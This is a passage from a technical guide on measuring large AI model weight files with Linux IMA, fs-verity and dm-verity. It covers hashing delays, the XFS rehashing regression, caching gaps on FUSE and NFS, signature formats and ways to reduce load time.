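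The saving shrinks or disappears when the model doesn't fit in memory, as with the 1 TB file on a host with 512 GB. When `open()` returns, the page cache holds the end of the file, but the server normally starts reading at the beginning. The kernel may evict the cached pages to make room for the new ones before the server reaches them, so the second read covers between 488 GB and the whole terabyte. At 7 GB/s, that adds 70 to 143 seconds to the nine minutes of hashing.

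Containers can run into this limit much earlier. Linux normally counts cached pages against the memory limit of the container whose process first read them. A container with a 64 GB limit can't keep 140 GB of weights in the cache, even on a host with plenty of free memory. A server in such a container should finish loading each file before it opens the next. If it opens all 30 first, IMA hashes all of them, and Linux drops the early files from the cache before the server can load them.

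### Why the CPU does the hashing

Biggers removed IMA's support for asynchronous hashing in March 2026, and Linux 7.1 was the first release without it. Before that, an administrator could set the boot parameter `ima.ahash_minsize` to make IMA use the kernel's asynchronous hashing interface for files above a chosen size. The interface can pass data to a separate crypto engine while the CPU does something else, so it seems ideal for weight files. Guides to tuning IMA may still recommend the parameter.

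One reason was speed. In Biggers's 2025 test, the engine on the Qualcomm chip hashed 55 MB/s, about one thirty-fourth of the CPU's rate. At that speed, hashing the example model would take 42 minutes. The engine did worse in the 2026 test, where hashing the 50,000 messages took 10.76 seconds and used 5.14 seconds of CPU time. That was more than 50 times the CPU time needed to do the whole job on the CPU, although the engine was supposed to save CPU time. A mailing-list reply in *Add support for qcrypto on shikra* lists the overheads of such hardware, including setting up memory transfers, waking the device and switching between processes.

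Those overheads are a smaller share of the work for large messages, and IMA could use pieces larger than 4,096 bytes. Biesheuvel still thought it highly unlikely that any message size would let the engine catch up. He explained that chip makers include such engines mainly for the small program that verifies the first stages of startup, where speed hardly matters. Torvalds (2025), in *crypto*, said he had never seen a separate crypto accelerator worth using unless it sat directly in the path of the data, as on a network card. However, the numbers come from Qualcomm chips, not from the accelerators in some server processors.

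The other reason was the quality of the code. A quick review by Biggers found these errors:

- Two threads that set up the shared hashing object at the same moment could leave one of them using memory that the kernel had already freed.
- If the kernel had found memory for only one buffer and the disk then returned a read error, the process waited forever.
- Some data could lie in a kind of kernel memory that the code didn't handle correctly, so the engine hashed the wrong part of memory or the kernel crashed.
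- Two functions put the length of the data into a variable that could be too small for it.

The last error did not put weight files at risk on an ordinary 64-bit server. One of the two functions went wrong only on 32-bit kernels, and the other handled data already in memory, such as a driver module. Where the error did occur, the length was cut to an unsigned 32-bit number, which ends just below 4.3 billion. A length of 4.7 GB would have shrunk to about 0.4 GB, and the digest would have covered less than a tenth of the data. The endless wait, however, could have affected weight files, and since the waiting process held IMA's lock, every other process that opened the same file would have waited too. On a kernel older than 7.1, it is safest to leave `ima.ahash_minsize` unset.

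### Measured overheads

Published tests of IMA mostly use small files. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel with and without IMA, using different numbers of threads. Their policy measured every program that ran and every file that root read, so they ran the compilation as root to have IMA measure all of it. The machines had no TPM chips, so they added the delay they had observed on a server with one. They called this an unrealistic stress test and found no noticeable overhead.

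Compiling the kernel isn't a stressful test for weights, though. The kernel's source is roughly 1 GB in tens of thousands of files, and IMA hashes each file once, however often the compiler opens it. Even generic C code hashes 1 GB in about three seconds, and the test spread that work over many cores and many minutes of compiling. A model server does very little computation per byte while it loads weights, so there is little other work to hide the hashing time. The researchers also plotted their results on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of a few percent is hard to see.

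*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a confidential virtual machine prove facts about a model, such as which weights produced a given answer. The researchers ran it with actual language models on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system hashes the model with SHA-256 from a Python program, not through IMA, so the results show how long hashing weights takes in general. The hashing rates below are calculated from the reported sizes and times.

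| Model | Size | Hashing, one prompt | Rate | Total for one prompt, without and with PAL\*M | Total for 50 prompts, without and with PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 GB | 27.2 s | 0.55 GB/s | 14.5 s, 43.3 s | 227 s, 256 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 GB | 16.3 s | 0.49 GB/s | 22.1 s, 40.6 s | 471 s, 490 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 7.15 GB | 14.6 s | 0.49 GB/s | 13.4 s, 29.9 s | 233 s, 249 s |

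Chantasantitam and colleagues report that overhead made up 66 percent of the total time for a single Llama prompt, so the run took nearly three times as long as it did without PAL\*M. For 50 prompts the share falls to 11 percent because the system hashes the model only once per session. With IMA the share can be much smaller because one hash serves for a much longer period. If the example server runs for a week after loading its weights, 75 seconds of hashing is about 0.01 percent of that time.

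The PAL\*M rate of about 0.5 GB/s is less than a third of what Biggers measured, even though the test processor belongs to a generation with SHA-256 instructions. Copying the weights and running the hash from Python probably explain much of the gap. At this rate, 140 GB would take a little over four minutes. The kernel should hash faster, but an operator of a confidential virtual machine has good reason to time it there before relying on the 75-second estimate.

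PAL\*M also has a different method for training data that is too large for memory. Hashing a whole file first would leave it open to later changes in storage, the same weakness that an ordinary IMA hash has when the kernel reads a page twice. The system instead hashes each record as the program reads it, and combines the results by multiplication:

MSH = h(b₁) · h(b₂) · … · h(bₙ)

Each b is one record joined to its index number, h turns b into a number, and the multiplication is modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The program can read the records in any order because the order of the factors doesn't affect the product. If an attacker swaps two records, the product changes because each record is hashed with its index.

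The researchers suggest that the method could also cover memory-mapped weights. They measured about 2.4 milliseconds per record, whatever the task. A 140 GB model has 34 million pages of 4,096 bytes, so treating every page as a record would take one core about 23 hours. With 16 MB records, combining them would take about 21 seconds, plus the time to hash the data. The method would require changes to the inference server, whereas IMA works with the server as it is.

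### When IMA hashes the same file again

Later opens return almost immediately as long as IMA has a cached result, but several events make IMA lose that result or treat it as invalid.

| Situation | What happens at the next open |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the file, and its inode is still in memory | IMA uses the cached result |
| The kernel has evicted the inode to free memory | IMA hashes the file again |
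| The host has rebooted, or someone has unmounted and remounted the volume | IMA hashes the file again |
| A program changed the file and closed it | IMA hashes the file again |
| A program opened the file for writing but changed nothing, on a filesystem without usable change detection | IMA hashes the file again |
| The server reaches the file through overlayfs, on a filesystem without usable change detection | IMA hashes the file at every open |
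| The file is on a FUSE filesystem that root mounted | IMA normally hashes the file at every open |
| Another machine changed the file in place on a network server | IMA may use an outdated cached result |

Hashing a file again takes as long as hashing it the first time, apart from any time the page cache saves, even if IMA adds no record to the measurement list.

Eviction is the usual cause of rehashing on a host that switches between models. The kernel can't evict an inode while a process has the file open or mapped, but it can once a GPU server has copied its weights and dropped the mappings. If the operator then loads a second large model, the kernel may free the first model's pages and inodes to make room. Switching back to the first model then adds another 75 seconds of hashing to the time it takes to read the model from storage.

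Change detection matters most with overlayfs, where a file has two inodes, one belonging to overlayfs and one to the underlying filesystem. IMA keeps its cached result with the overlayfs inode, but a change to the content may appear only on the underlying one. At each open, IMA therefore compares the underlying file's change counter with the value it saved. If the filesystem provides no usable counter, IMA has to assume that the file has changed.

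### The XFS regression

That assumption caused problems on XFS, a common filesystem for large files and the default on Red Hat's distributions. XFS keeps a version counter for each file, called `i_version`. Until Linux 6.12, it reported this counter in a field named the change cookie when other kernel code requested a file's attributes. IMA read the cookie and saved it with the digest.

Linux 6.13 switched XFS to multigrain timestamps. Linux normally takes file times from a clock that advances only every few milliseconds, so two quick changes can get the same time. With multigrain timestamps, the kernel uses a finer clock for a change if anything has read the file's time since the previous change. The change time, or ctime, then reliably shows that something about the file has changed, and XFS stopped reporting the cookie.

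IMA still requested the cookie, and when it received none, it saved zero. At the next open through overlayfs, it read `i_version` directly from the inode instead. That value wasn't zero, so IMA wrongly treated the file as changed, hashed it, and saved zero again. The same thing happened at the following open.

Frederick Lawler of Cloudflare found the fault while testing Linux 6.18 with tmpfs layered over XFS. He reported it on 11 December 2025, as quoted by Layton (2025), in *xfs/ima*. The test script he later sent with a patch shows the problem with a small program. It makes an XFS filesystem in a 300 MB file, puts an overlay on top of it and copies `/bin/date` into the lower layer. It then loads an IMA rule that audits programs run by one user, and runs the copy three times as that user. IMA should write exactly one audit entry; otherwise the script reports a failure.

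Hardly anyone would notice the extra work for a file as small as `/bin/date`. With weights inside a container image on XFS, the example host would hash the whole model for every worker. If eight workers each opened all 30 files, hashing would take about 10 minutes instead of 75 seconds, and about 72 minutes for the 1 TB model. A loader that opens each file twice, once to read the header and once to map it, would double both times.

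Weights that the server accesses directly on XFS are much less affected, because the check at every open applies only to stacked filesystems. Mounting the host's `/srv/models` into the container also avoids this check, since the file then has only one inode. On a plain XFS volume, the only unnecessary hash left occurs after a program opens a file for writing and closes it without changing it.

In his reply, Layton proposed using ctime when a filesystem reports no cookie. His untested sketch combined the seconds and nanoseconds of the time into one number with exclusive-or, which can give the same result for different times. For example, 10 seconds and 3 nanoseconds gives 9, as does 11 seconds and 2 nanoseconds. Lawler's second version compared the complete times to rule out such collisions. Version 6, which he posted to a Linux kernel mailing list on 9 February 2026, converted the time to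 a single count of nanoseconds to avoid extra storage.

The merged fix, Zohar's change of March 2026, instead makes IMA fall back to `i_version` when there is no cookie, and assume a file has changed only if the filesystem supports neither. Lawler reviewed and tested it, and it arrived in Linux 7.1. It restores the old behaviour on XFS, which still maintains the counter. The ctime proposal would also have helped filesystems with a reliable ctime but no version counter, whose files IMA still hashes at every open through an overlay.

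XFS can also advance `i_version` when the kernel updates a file's last access time, so IMA may occasionally rehash a file whose contents haven't changed. Mounting the volume read-only or with `noatime` prevents those updates.

Mainline kernels from 6.13 to 7.0 had the fault when they were released. Zohar marked the fix for the stable kernels, and Lawler had asked for his own patch to reach at least 6.18, but a particular distribution may not have included the backport. Because the version number alone doesn't show whether a kernel has the fix, an administrator can search the kernel package's changelog for "fallback to using i_version", or open a large file twice inside the container and compare how long each open takes.

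### FUSE and network filesystems

A FUSE program can change a file without a write through the kernel. If root mounted the filesystem, IMA therefore discards its cached result by default and hashes the file again at every open. When eight workers each open the whole 140 GB model from a cloud storage bucket mounted this way, IMA hashes the whole model eight times. Unless the FUSE program lets the kernel keep cached pages between opens, each hash also reads the data from the bucket again, for a total of more than 1.1 TB of traffic each time the server starts.

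IMA can hash files too rarely on network filesystems such as NFS. On a filesystem without layers, IMA checks for changes only when a program on the same host closes the file after writing. If another machine overwrites weight file 7 on the NFS server, the client eventually detects the change and fetches the new pages. But no program on the client has written to the file, so IMA can keep using the old result as long as the inode stays in memory. The inference server would then load the new weights while the measurement list contained only the old weights' digest and no violation.

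Replacing the file by renaming a new one over it is less dangerous, because the client then gets a new inode and IMA hashes the file. A better solution is to copy the model to a local volume before starting the server. If the weights have to stay on NFS, the operator can unmount and remount the share before each start, which removes the old inodes, and make the exported directory read-only for every machine. A verifier would have to trust that the operator did both.

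### Reducing the delay

Opening the weight files in parallel before the server starts is the simplest remedy:

```
#!/bin/sh
find /srv/models/chat-70b -name '*.safetensors' -print0 |
  xargs -0 -n 1 -P 8 head -c 1 > /dev/null
```

Processing eight files at a time reduces the estimate for the local drive from 75 seconds to 20. Systemd can run the script through `ExecStartPre=` in the service definition. Its default 90-second start timeout also applies to that step, so a larger model needs a higher `TimeoutStartSec=`. The script doesn't help if IMA discards its cached results at every open, or if the container's memory limit is smaller than the model.

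The script also adds the 30 weight records whatever the server loads afterwards, so the test of the policy should run without it.

A host that switches between models can keep the cached results by holding the files open:

```
#!/bin/bash
for f in /srv/models/chat-70b/*.safetensors; do exec {fd}<"$f"; done
sleep infinity
```

This ties up very little memory because the kernel can still drop the cached pages, but the inodes and IMA's records of them stay. The script counts as a reader, so it suits a read-only volume, where no writer can cause a violation. The operator also has to trust the storage for as long as the script runs, because IMA doesn't hash dropped pages again.

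File size determines how well the work spreads over several cores. Files of about 5 GB are a good compromise, and many publishers already release models that way. For a large GGUF file, llama.cpp includes a tool that splits it:

```
llama-gguf-split --split --split-max-size 5G model.gguf model-split
```

Splitting a model produces files with their own digests, so the verifier needs new reference values. The operator should split the model once and distribute the same files to every host.

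Ext4 and Btrfs report the change cookie and didn't have the XFS problem. XFS works equally well on a kernel with the fix. In either case, mounting the model directory into the container is better than including the weights in the image.

The boot parameter `ima_hash=` selects the algorithm for files whose `security.ima` attribute doesn't specify one. SHA-256 is the sensible choice on a processor with instructions for it. On an older server, an administrator can compare its speed with that of SHA-512 using the benchmark in the kernel's test suite, from Google's *hash test template* (2025). This requires a kernel built with those tests. SHA-1 might be faster, but its known collisions rule it out.

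On older kernels, the code that uses the processor's SHA-256 instructions can be a separate module. If it loads after IMA has started, IMA may keep using slower generic C code until the next reboot. Building the module into the kernel solves this. Newer kernels enable the fast code by default for most algorithms.

An operator who still finds the delay too long can use fs-verity, which avoids hashing the whole file at the first open after a restart.

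### Measuring the delay

Four timings show which part of the system is slow. They add records and need a writable volume with room for one more file, so they belong on a test host with the same hardware and policy. The administrator runs them as root:

```
F=/srv/models/chat-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors
systemctl stop inference
umount /srv/models && mount /srv/models
time head -c 1 $F > /dev/null
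time head -c 1 $F > /dev/null
cp $F /srv/models/hashtest && sync -f /srv/models
time head -c 1 /srv/models/hashtest > /dev/null
dd if=$F of=/dev/null bs=16M iflag=direct
rm /srv/models/hashtest
```

Unmounting the volume clears its cached pages and IMA's cached results, so the first timing covers storage and hashing together. The second should be a few milliseconds. Copying the file leaves its pages in memory, so the timing of `hashtest` covers only the hash. The `dd` command reads the original directly from storage and prints the rate. IMA already has a cached result for that file, so the direct read doesn't add a record with a zero digest.

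| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The first open takes about as long as the hash alone | The processor core is the limit; open more files in parallel |
| The first open takes about as long as the direct read | Storage is the limit; extra cores won't help |
| The first open takes about as long as both together | The kernel isn't reading far enough ahead |
| The second open takes seconds | IMA isn't keeping its cached result |
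| The hash alone takes around 13 seconds for 4.7 GB | IMA is probably using generic C code |

A server that runs in a container needs the two `head` timings inside the container as well, because overlayfs may behave differently from the volume underneath. To see the delay in the server itself, the administrator can start it under `strace` with `-T`, which prints the time each call took:

```
strace -f -T -e trace=openat -o /root/opens.txt vllm serve /srv/models/chat-70b
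grep safetensors /root/opens.txt
```

On a host that matches the estimates, the first open of each weight file should take about 2.5 seconds. Workers that open the same file at the same moment will take about as long because they wait for the lock. Later opens should take well under a millisecond.

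## Recording fs-verity digests instead of full file hashes

With an ordinary IMA file hash, the kernel has to read all of a large weight file before `open()` returns, and the digest can't check pages that the kernel drops from memory and later reads again. fs-verity, a feature of some Linux filesystems, deals with both problems. It stores a tree of hashes with the file, and the kernel uses the tree to check each block when reading it from storage. IMA can then record a single digest that covers the whole tree, without reading the file.

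### The tree and its digest

The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes how the kernel builds a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree, for a file. The kernel divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 fit into one block. The kernel then hashes these blocks of hashes in the same way and continues until only one block remains. The hash of that block is the root hash.

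For a 4.7 GB weight file, the levels have these sizes:

| Level | Blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| File content | 1,147,461 | 4.7 GB |
| Hashes of the content | 8,965 | 36.7 MB |
| Hashes of those blocks | 71 | 291 kB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 kB |

The hashes take up 37 MB, or 0.8 percent of the file. All 30 files need about 1.1 GB of hashes, and a 1 TB model needs about 7.9 GB.

The root hash alone doesn't identify a file. If someone saved the top block of this tree as a separate 4 kB file, that small file would have the same root hash as the 4.7 GB original. The kernel therefore writes the root hash into a 256-byte descriptor, together with the file size, the block size, the hash algorithm and an optional salt (a value that goes in front of every block before hashing). The hash of the descriptor is the fs-verity digest:

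fs-verity digest = H(descriptor)

### The check on each read

When the server first uses a page of weight file 7, the kernel reads the data from storage, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash in the tree. It also checks the block containing that hash against the level above, and so on up to the root hash. An attacker who controls the storage could change a weight block and its stored hash together, but the changed hash block would fail the check one level up. Changing every level would produce a different root hash, and so a different digest in IMA's record.

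The kernel stops climbing the tree when it reaches a hash block it has already checked. In a sequential read, this happens at the lowest level for 127 of every 128 blocks. Random reads are slower because they need more hash blocks from storage.

If a block fails the check, the server never receives it. A `read()` call returns an input/output error, and a server that has memory-mapped the file gets a SIGBUS signal, which normally ends the process. Either error looks like a failing disk to an administrator.

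The kernel doesn't recheck a page that stays in memory, but it repeats the check if it drops the page and reads it again. A cloud provider therefore can't return the correct weights when IMA measures the file and then return different ones later. fs-verity doesn't protect against changes to the weights in memory.

### Enabling fs-verity and writing the rule

The example assumes that `/srv/models` is an ext4 volume. The `fsverity` command comes from the fsverity-utils project.

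Reference values should come from a different machine, where the administrator has a copy of the model and the publisher's checksums. The `digest` subcommand computes the fs-verity digest in user space, so that machine's filesystem doesn't have to support fs-verity:

```
sha256sum -c SHA256SUMS
fsverity digest --hash-alg=sha256 --block-size=4096 *.safetensors *.json *.jinja
```

On the host, the administrator finishes copying the files and then enables fs-verity on each one. No program may have a file open for writing at that point or hold a writable mapping of it, or the command fails with "Text file busy". The volume also has to be writable, because the kernel stores the tree on it. The device name here is an example:

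```
systemctl stop inference
umount /srv/models
tune2fs -O verity /dev/nvme1n1
mount -o rw /srv/models
find /srv/models/chat-70b -type f -print0 |
  xargs -0 -n 1 -P 8 fsverity enable --hash-alg=sha256 --block-size=4096
```

The `tune2fs` step is needed only once per volume. Afterward, kernels without fs-verity support can mount the volume only as read-only, and old versions of the ext4 repair tool can't check it.

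Enabling fs-verity on a large file takes a while, but an administrator can safely interrupt it. If the process stops halfway, fs-verity is not enabled on the file.

The rule for the model volume in the example policy then becomes:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=5d0c7a3e-91b4-4f2a-8c66-0e7b1f94d2a8 digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2
```

Zohar (2022) wrote the `digest_type=verity` option, which is in Linux 5.19 and later. The rule covers every file on the volume, so the tokenizer, chat template and configuration files need fs-verity too. This is why the `find` command isn't limited to weight files.

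After changing the policy, the administrator sets the volume to mount read-only, reboots and starts the server. The record for weight file 7 should look like this, again with invented digests:

```
10 d2f0…6c3e ima-ngv2 verity:sha256:5be8…90a7 /srv/models/chat-70b/model-00007-of-00030.safetensors
```

### The digest type in the record

The `ima-ngv2` template's digest field, `d-ngv2`, puts the type of digest before the algorithm name. The type is `verity` for an fs-verity digest and `ima` for an ordinary file hash. With the binary headers, the record takes 149 bytes, nine more than in the default format.

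The kernel accepts a `digest_type=verity` rule without this template and only logs a notice, "verity rules should include d-ngv2". The record then shows `sha256:5be8…90a7`, in the same format as an ordinary hash. A verifier who compares it with the publisher's SHA-256 value will find a mismatch and may suspect tampering.

Leaving out the type also creates a security problem. An fs-verity digest is the SHA-256 hash of a 256-byte descriptor, so a 256-byte file containing only that descriptor would produce the same `sha256:` value as the 4.7 GB weight file. Recording the type lets a verifier tell them apart.

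An administrator who wants the digest type in every record can set `ima_template=ima-ngv2` on the kernel command line. The verifier's software has to support the format in either case.

### Files without an fs-verity digest

If the rule matches a file that doesn't have fs-verity enabled, IMA doesn't fall back to hashing the file. The Linux kernel code fills the digest with zeros, keeps the `verity` prefix and adds the record as usual:

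```
10 47ab…e905 ima-ngv2 verity:sha256:0000…0000 /srv/models/chat-70b/tokenizer.json
```

As with direct I/O, the server can still open the file and the list replays correctly, so a verifier has to look for the zeros.

This command prints every record with a zero digest, including those from violations and direct I/O:

```
awk '$4 ~ /:0+$/ {print $3, $4, $5}' \
  /sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/ascii_runtime_measurements
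```

IMA records the reason in the audit log as `no-verity-digest` if the file has no fs-verity digest, and as `invalid-verity-digest` if IMA couldn't get the digest for some other reason.

The same change affected ordinary file hashes. Before Linux 5.19, a disk error during hashing left no record. IMA now records a zero digest in that case too, unless it runs short of memory.

A zero digest most likely comes from running `fsverity enable` while the new rule is active. The command opens the file for reading, which triggers the rule before the file has a digest. IMA adds a zero record and marks the file as measured, so it doesn't add the real digest when the server opens the file later. Unmounting and mounting the volume clears the mark, but the zero records stay in the list until the next reboot. Enabling fs-verity under the old policy and then rebooting with the new one is cleaner, though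 the processor then hashes the model twice, because the old rule makes IMA compute the ordinary hash of each file as `fsverity enable` opens it.

Files in container images can also get zero digests. IMA requests the fs-verity digest for the inode that the server opened. When the server opens a file through overlayfs, that inode belongs to overlayfs, while the Merkle tree is attached to the inode on the underlying disk, so the recorded digest will probably be zeros. Mounting the host's `/srv/models` into the container avoids the problem.

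Direct I/O no longer causes zero digests, because IMA gets the fs-verity digest without reading the file. The kernel turns direct reads of an fs-verity file into ordinary reads through the page cache, where the block checks apply. llama.cpp's `dio` mode therefore produces a proper record but loses the speed advantage of direct I/O.

### Where the time goes

fs-verity doesn't eliminate the hashing. The kernel hashes the whole file once when the administrator enables the feature, and hashes each block again when it reads the block from storage. Opening the file requires only a lookup that takes the same short time for any file size.

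The table uses the same drive and hashing rates as the earlier estimates. The hashing rate suits fs-verity because Biggers measured it on inputs the size of fs-verity's blocks.

| Step, for the 140 GB model | Ordinary file hash | fs-verity |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the files on a host | None | 75 s, or about 20 s with eight files at a time |
| Opening all files after a reboot | 75 s, or 20 s with eight at a time | Milliseconds |
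| Reading the weights | No further hashing | 75 s of processor time, which several cores can share |
| Opening the files again after the kernel has evicted their inodes | 75 s, or 20 s with eight at a time | Milliseconds |

On ext4, the kernel puts completed storage requests on a work queue and checks them there, so several cores can check different parts of the same file. Four cores at the measured rate can keep up with the 7 GB/s drive, so the server could load the model in about 20 seconds, as it would without IMA. If all the checks ran on one core, loading would take 75 seconds. The documentation calls sequential read performance excellent but gives no figures, so an operator should time a load on the actual hardware.

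Biggers's code for alternating between two SHA-256 hashes on one core speeds up these checks. The gains he measured would cut 75 seconds of processor time to about 38 on an AMD Zen 4 server chip and about 54 on an Intel Sapphire Rapids chip. In *Merge tag 'fsverity-for-linus'*, Torvalds (2026) accepted another set of changes for Linux 7.0, some of which make fs-verity faster and reduce its memory use.

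The advantage is greatest for a 1 TB model in a single file on a host with 512 GB of memory. With an ordinary hash, the server waits about nine minutes in `open()` and then has to reread at least 488 GB, which the kernel doesn't check. With fs-verity, the server can start reading at once. The drive delivers the whole terabyte in about two and a half minutes, and the kernel checks every block, including any it has to reread. Hashing the file on one core still takes about nine minutes, but this happens only once, when the administrator enables fs-verity.

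Using fs-verity also reduces hashing when a machine loads only part of a file. If an operator spreads the layers of a large model over four machines and each reads a quarter of the file, each machine hashes only about a quarter of it, whereas an ordinary file hash would require each to hash the whole file.

### Limits

**The file becomes read-only.** Once fs-verity is enabled on a file, nobody, including root, can write to it, truncate it or turn fs-verity off. This closes several gaps in ordinary measurement, because a program can't modify a weight file in place and a running server can't cause an IMA violation by opening one for writing. A loader that opens files in `r+` mode by default, such as NumPy's `memmap`, will fail with "Operation not permitted". Administrators can still rename, delete or replace the file. To update a model, they put new files in place and enable fs-verity on them.

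**Few filesystems support fs-verity.** The documentation lists ext4 and f2fs since Linux 5.4 and Btrfs since 5.15. According to the documentation, network filesystems could support it in principle, but none does.

XFS is the most important filesystem for a model host that lacks fs-verity support. Albershteyn (2026) posted the tenth version of a 22-patch series, *fs-verity support for XFS with post EOF merkle tree*, on 20 May 2026. Biggers agreed that it could be merged for Linux 7.2 if the XFS maintainer considered it ready, but in early June the developers were still resolving conflicts with other changes. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from an automated kernel-testing service, shows the series still under test on 11 July, which was probably too late for 7.2. On a filesystem without support, `fsverity enable` fails with "Inappropriate ioctl for device". The message "Operation not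 supported" usually means that the kernel lacks the feature or that the ext4 volume still needs the `tune2fs` step.

A weight file's fs-verity digest depends on the block size, salt and hash algorithm, so a verifier and all hosts have to agree on these. The simplest choice is SHA-256 with 4,096-byte blocks and no salt. Before Linux 6.3, the block size had to equal the processor's page size, so an Arm server with 64 KB pages and an older kernel can't produce the same digests as an x86 server.

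A file's fs-verity digest differs from the SHA-256 value that the model publisher lists, whatever settings are used. To link the two, someone has to check a copy of the file against the published value and then compute the fs-verity digest from that copy. Anyone with the files can repeat the calculation, so a verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's digests.

`cp`, `rsync` and most backup programs copy a file's content but not its Merkle tree, so the copy is an ordinary file without fs-verity. Restoring the weights from a backup therefore causes 30 zero digests at the next start, even though the weights are correct. The administrator has to either run `fsverity enable` on each host after copying, or prepare the volume on one machine and distribute an image of the whole filesystem, which includes the trees.

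fs-verity also has its own signature check, separate from IMA's. The documentation advises great care with this feature. It doesn't force any file to have fs-verity enabled, it trusts the same set of keys for every file, and the kernel ignores the validity dates of certificates. Measuring with IMA doesn't require it.

### Signatures and format 3

A record can include a signature as well as a digest. The verifier then needs only the signer's public key, not a list of reference values for every model release. IMA takes the signature from the file's `security.ima` attribute. An administrator can add the signature after enabling fs-verity, which leaves the file's attributes writable.

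The template for this is `ima-sigv2`, which contains the same fields as `ima-ngv2` plus the signature. The Linux kernel's policy description uses `template=ima-sigv3` in its example, but that name isn't in the list of templates that arrived with the feature, in Zohar, in *Merge tag 'integrity-v5.19'*. A policy copied from the example will probably fail to load. The rule should be:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=5d0c7a3e-91b4-4f2a-8c66-0e7b1f94d2a8 digest_type=verity template=ima-sigv2
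```

The "v3" in the example is the signature format version. In format 2, the signer signs the file's hash directly. That would be dangerous with fs-verity, because an fs-verity digest is the hash of a 256-byte descriptor. An attacker could build the descriptor for an altered weight file, save it as an ordinary 256-byte file and persuade the signer to sign it. The signature would then also be valid for the altered weights.

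Format 3 prevents this by adding the type of digest to the signed data:

signature = Sign(H(type || algorithm || digest))

A signature on an ordinary file hash contains a different type, so it doesn't match an fs-verity digest with the same value.

Until Linux 7.1, format 3 worked only for fs-verity digests. Zohar's changes of April 2026 extended it to ordinary file hashes, as the Linux kernel's commit log describes, and also changed the options for appraisal rules. A rule with `appraise_type=imasig` accepts formats 2 and 3, while `appraise_type=sigv3` accepts only format 3. This rule blocks access to any file on the model volume without a valid format 3 signature on its fs-verity digest:

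```
appraise func=FILE_CHECK fsuuid=5d0c7a3e-91b4-4f2a-8c66-0e7b1f94d2a8 digest_type=verity appraise_type=sigv3
```

The order of the two options matters, because the policy description requires `digest_type=verity` to come first.

A commit of 27 April 2026 fixed two faults in the first version of the extension. IMA didn't read the hash algorithm from a format 3 signature on an ordinary file hash, so a signature made with SHA-512 could fail on a host whose default is SHA-256. The kernel also rejected `appraise_type=sigv3` in rules for driver modules and for kernels started through kexec. Operators who want to sign ordinary file hashes in format 3 should check that their kernel includes this fix.

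### A read-only disk for the weights

dm-verity applies the same kind of tree to an entire disk or partition. The administrator builds a filesystem image with the model in it, computes the tree and gets one root hash for the whole volume. When the kernel sets up the volume, it takes the root hash as a parameter and checks every block it reads against it. The volume can use any filesystem, including XFS, but nobody can change it afterwards. The kernel documentation recommends dm-verity for read-only filesystems and fs-verity for files that have to live on a writable one.

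Tinfoil, a company that runs models inside confidential virtual machines, builds its service on this design and doesn't rely on IMA to identify the weights. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the initial startup files, but the weights load later. Tinfoil connects them to the processor's signed report in several steps:

1. A tool named modelwrap turns weights from Hugging Face into a read-only volume and computes its root hash.
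2. A configuration file, `tinfoil-config.yml`, contains that root hash.
3. The kernel command line contains the SHA-256 hash of the configuration file, and the signed report covers the command line.
4. During startup, the machine compares the configuration file with that hash, and rejects any volume that doesn't match the root hash in the file.
5. The company publishes the expected measurements in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed, and the client's software compares them with the report before it sends a prompt.

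A user therefore has to check only one set of measurements, which covers the weights and everything else on the volume, and has no measurement list to replay. This design is less flexible, because switching to another model requires a new configuration file, a new release and a restart of the virtual machine. Tinfoil runs each model in its own virtual machine, so this matters less there than on a host that switches between models.

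The root hash also covers the whole volume, so it doesn't show which files the server opened. If a volume held both the 16-bit model and a version compressed to 4 bits, the root hash would be the same whichever one the server loaded, but IMA's records would show which one it was.

An operator can combine the two methods by applying an ordinary `measure` rule to files on a dm-verity volume. The records then contain the SHA-256 values that publishers list, and the kernel still checks pages that it rereads, but the server has to wait for the full hash. The volume's root hash can also appear in the measurement list. The kernel document *dm-ima* describes records that the kernel submits when it sets up a dm-verity device, and the example policy's CRITICAL_DATA rule covers them if the policy is active by then.

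### Choosing a method

On the example host, fs-verity is the best choice for the model volume if the volume uses ext4 and the verifier can handle the new record format. It helps most when someone else controls the storage or when the host often switches models. Python files, libraries and settings are small and change with updates, so ordinary hashes are simpler for them. On XFS, the operator has to choose between ordinary hashes and a dm-verity volume until the filesystem supports fs-verity.

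| | Ordinary file hash | fs-verity digest | dm-verity volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before the server can read | A hash of the whole file after each reboot or eviction | A short lookup | None per file |
| Checks on later reads from storage | None | Every block | Every block |
| Evidence | One record per file that a program opened | One record per file that a program opened | One root hash for the volume |
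| Reference value | The SHA-256 value that the publisher lists | A digest computed from a checked copy, with fixed settings | The root hash of an image that others can rebuild |
| Filesystems | Any, but weak evidence on FUSE and network filesystems | ext4, f2fs, Btrfs | Any local filesystem, read-only |
| Changing the model | Copy the files | Copy the files and enable fs-verity on each host | Build a new image and distribute its root hash |
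| Most suitable for | Small files, and weights on storage the verifier trusts | Large weights on a host that switches models | Fixed deployments, especially confidential virtual machines |

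## Keeping the measurement list small when models are swapped often

fs-verity shortens the wait when a host switches models, but it doesn't reduce the number of records. A verifier needs every record since the last reboot to recompute PCR 10, so ordinary kernels never remove one and the measurement list only grows. On most hosts it stays small enough to ignore. On a host that loads new models many times a day, the operator needs to know what makes the list grow and how to move old records out of the kernel without breaking the evidence.

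### What adds a record

Before adding a record for a file, IMA looks for a cached result. If that result is still valid, IMA does nothing more. Otherwise it measures the file, builds a record, and looks up the record's template hash in a hash table of earlier records. If the hash is already there, IMA drops the new record and doesn't extend the register.

The template hash covers the digest and the path, so a change to either one produces a new record.

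| Event | New records |
|---|---|
| The server loads a model for the first time since boot | One per file, about 35 for the example model |
| The server restarts with the same files at the same paths | None |
| The operator updates two of the 35 files | Two |
| The operator copies the unchanged model to a new directory and loads it from there | 35 |
| A program writes to a weight file while the server has it open | One for the violation, even if the list already has an identical one |

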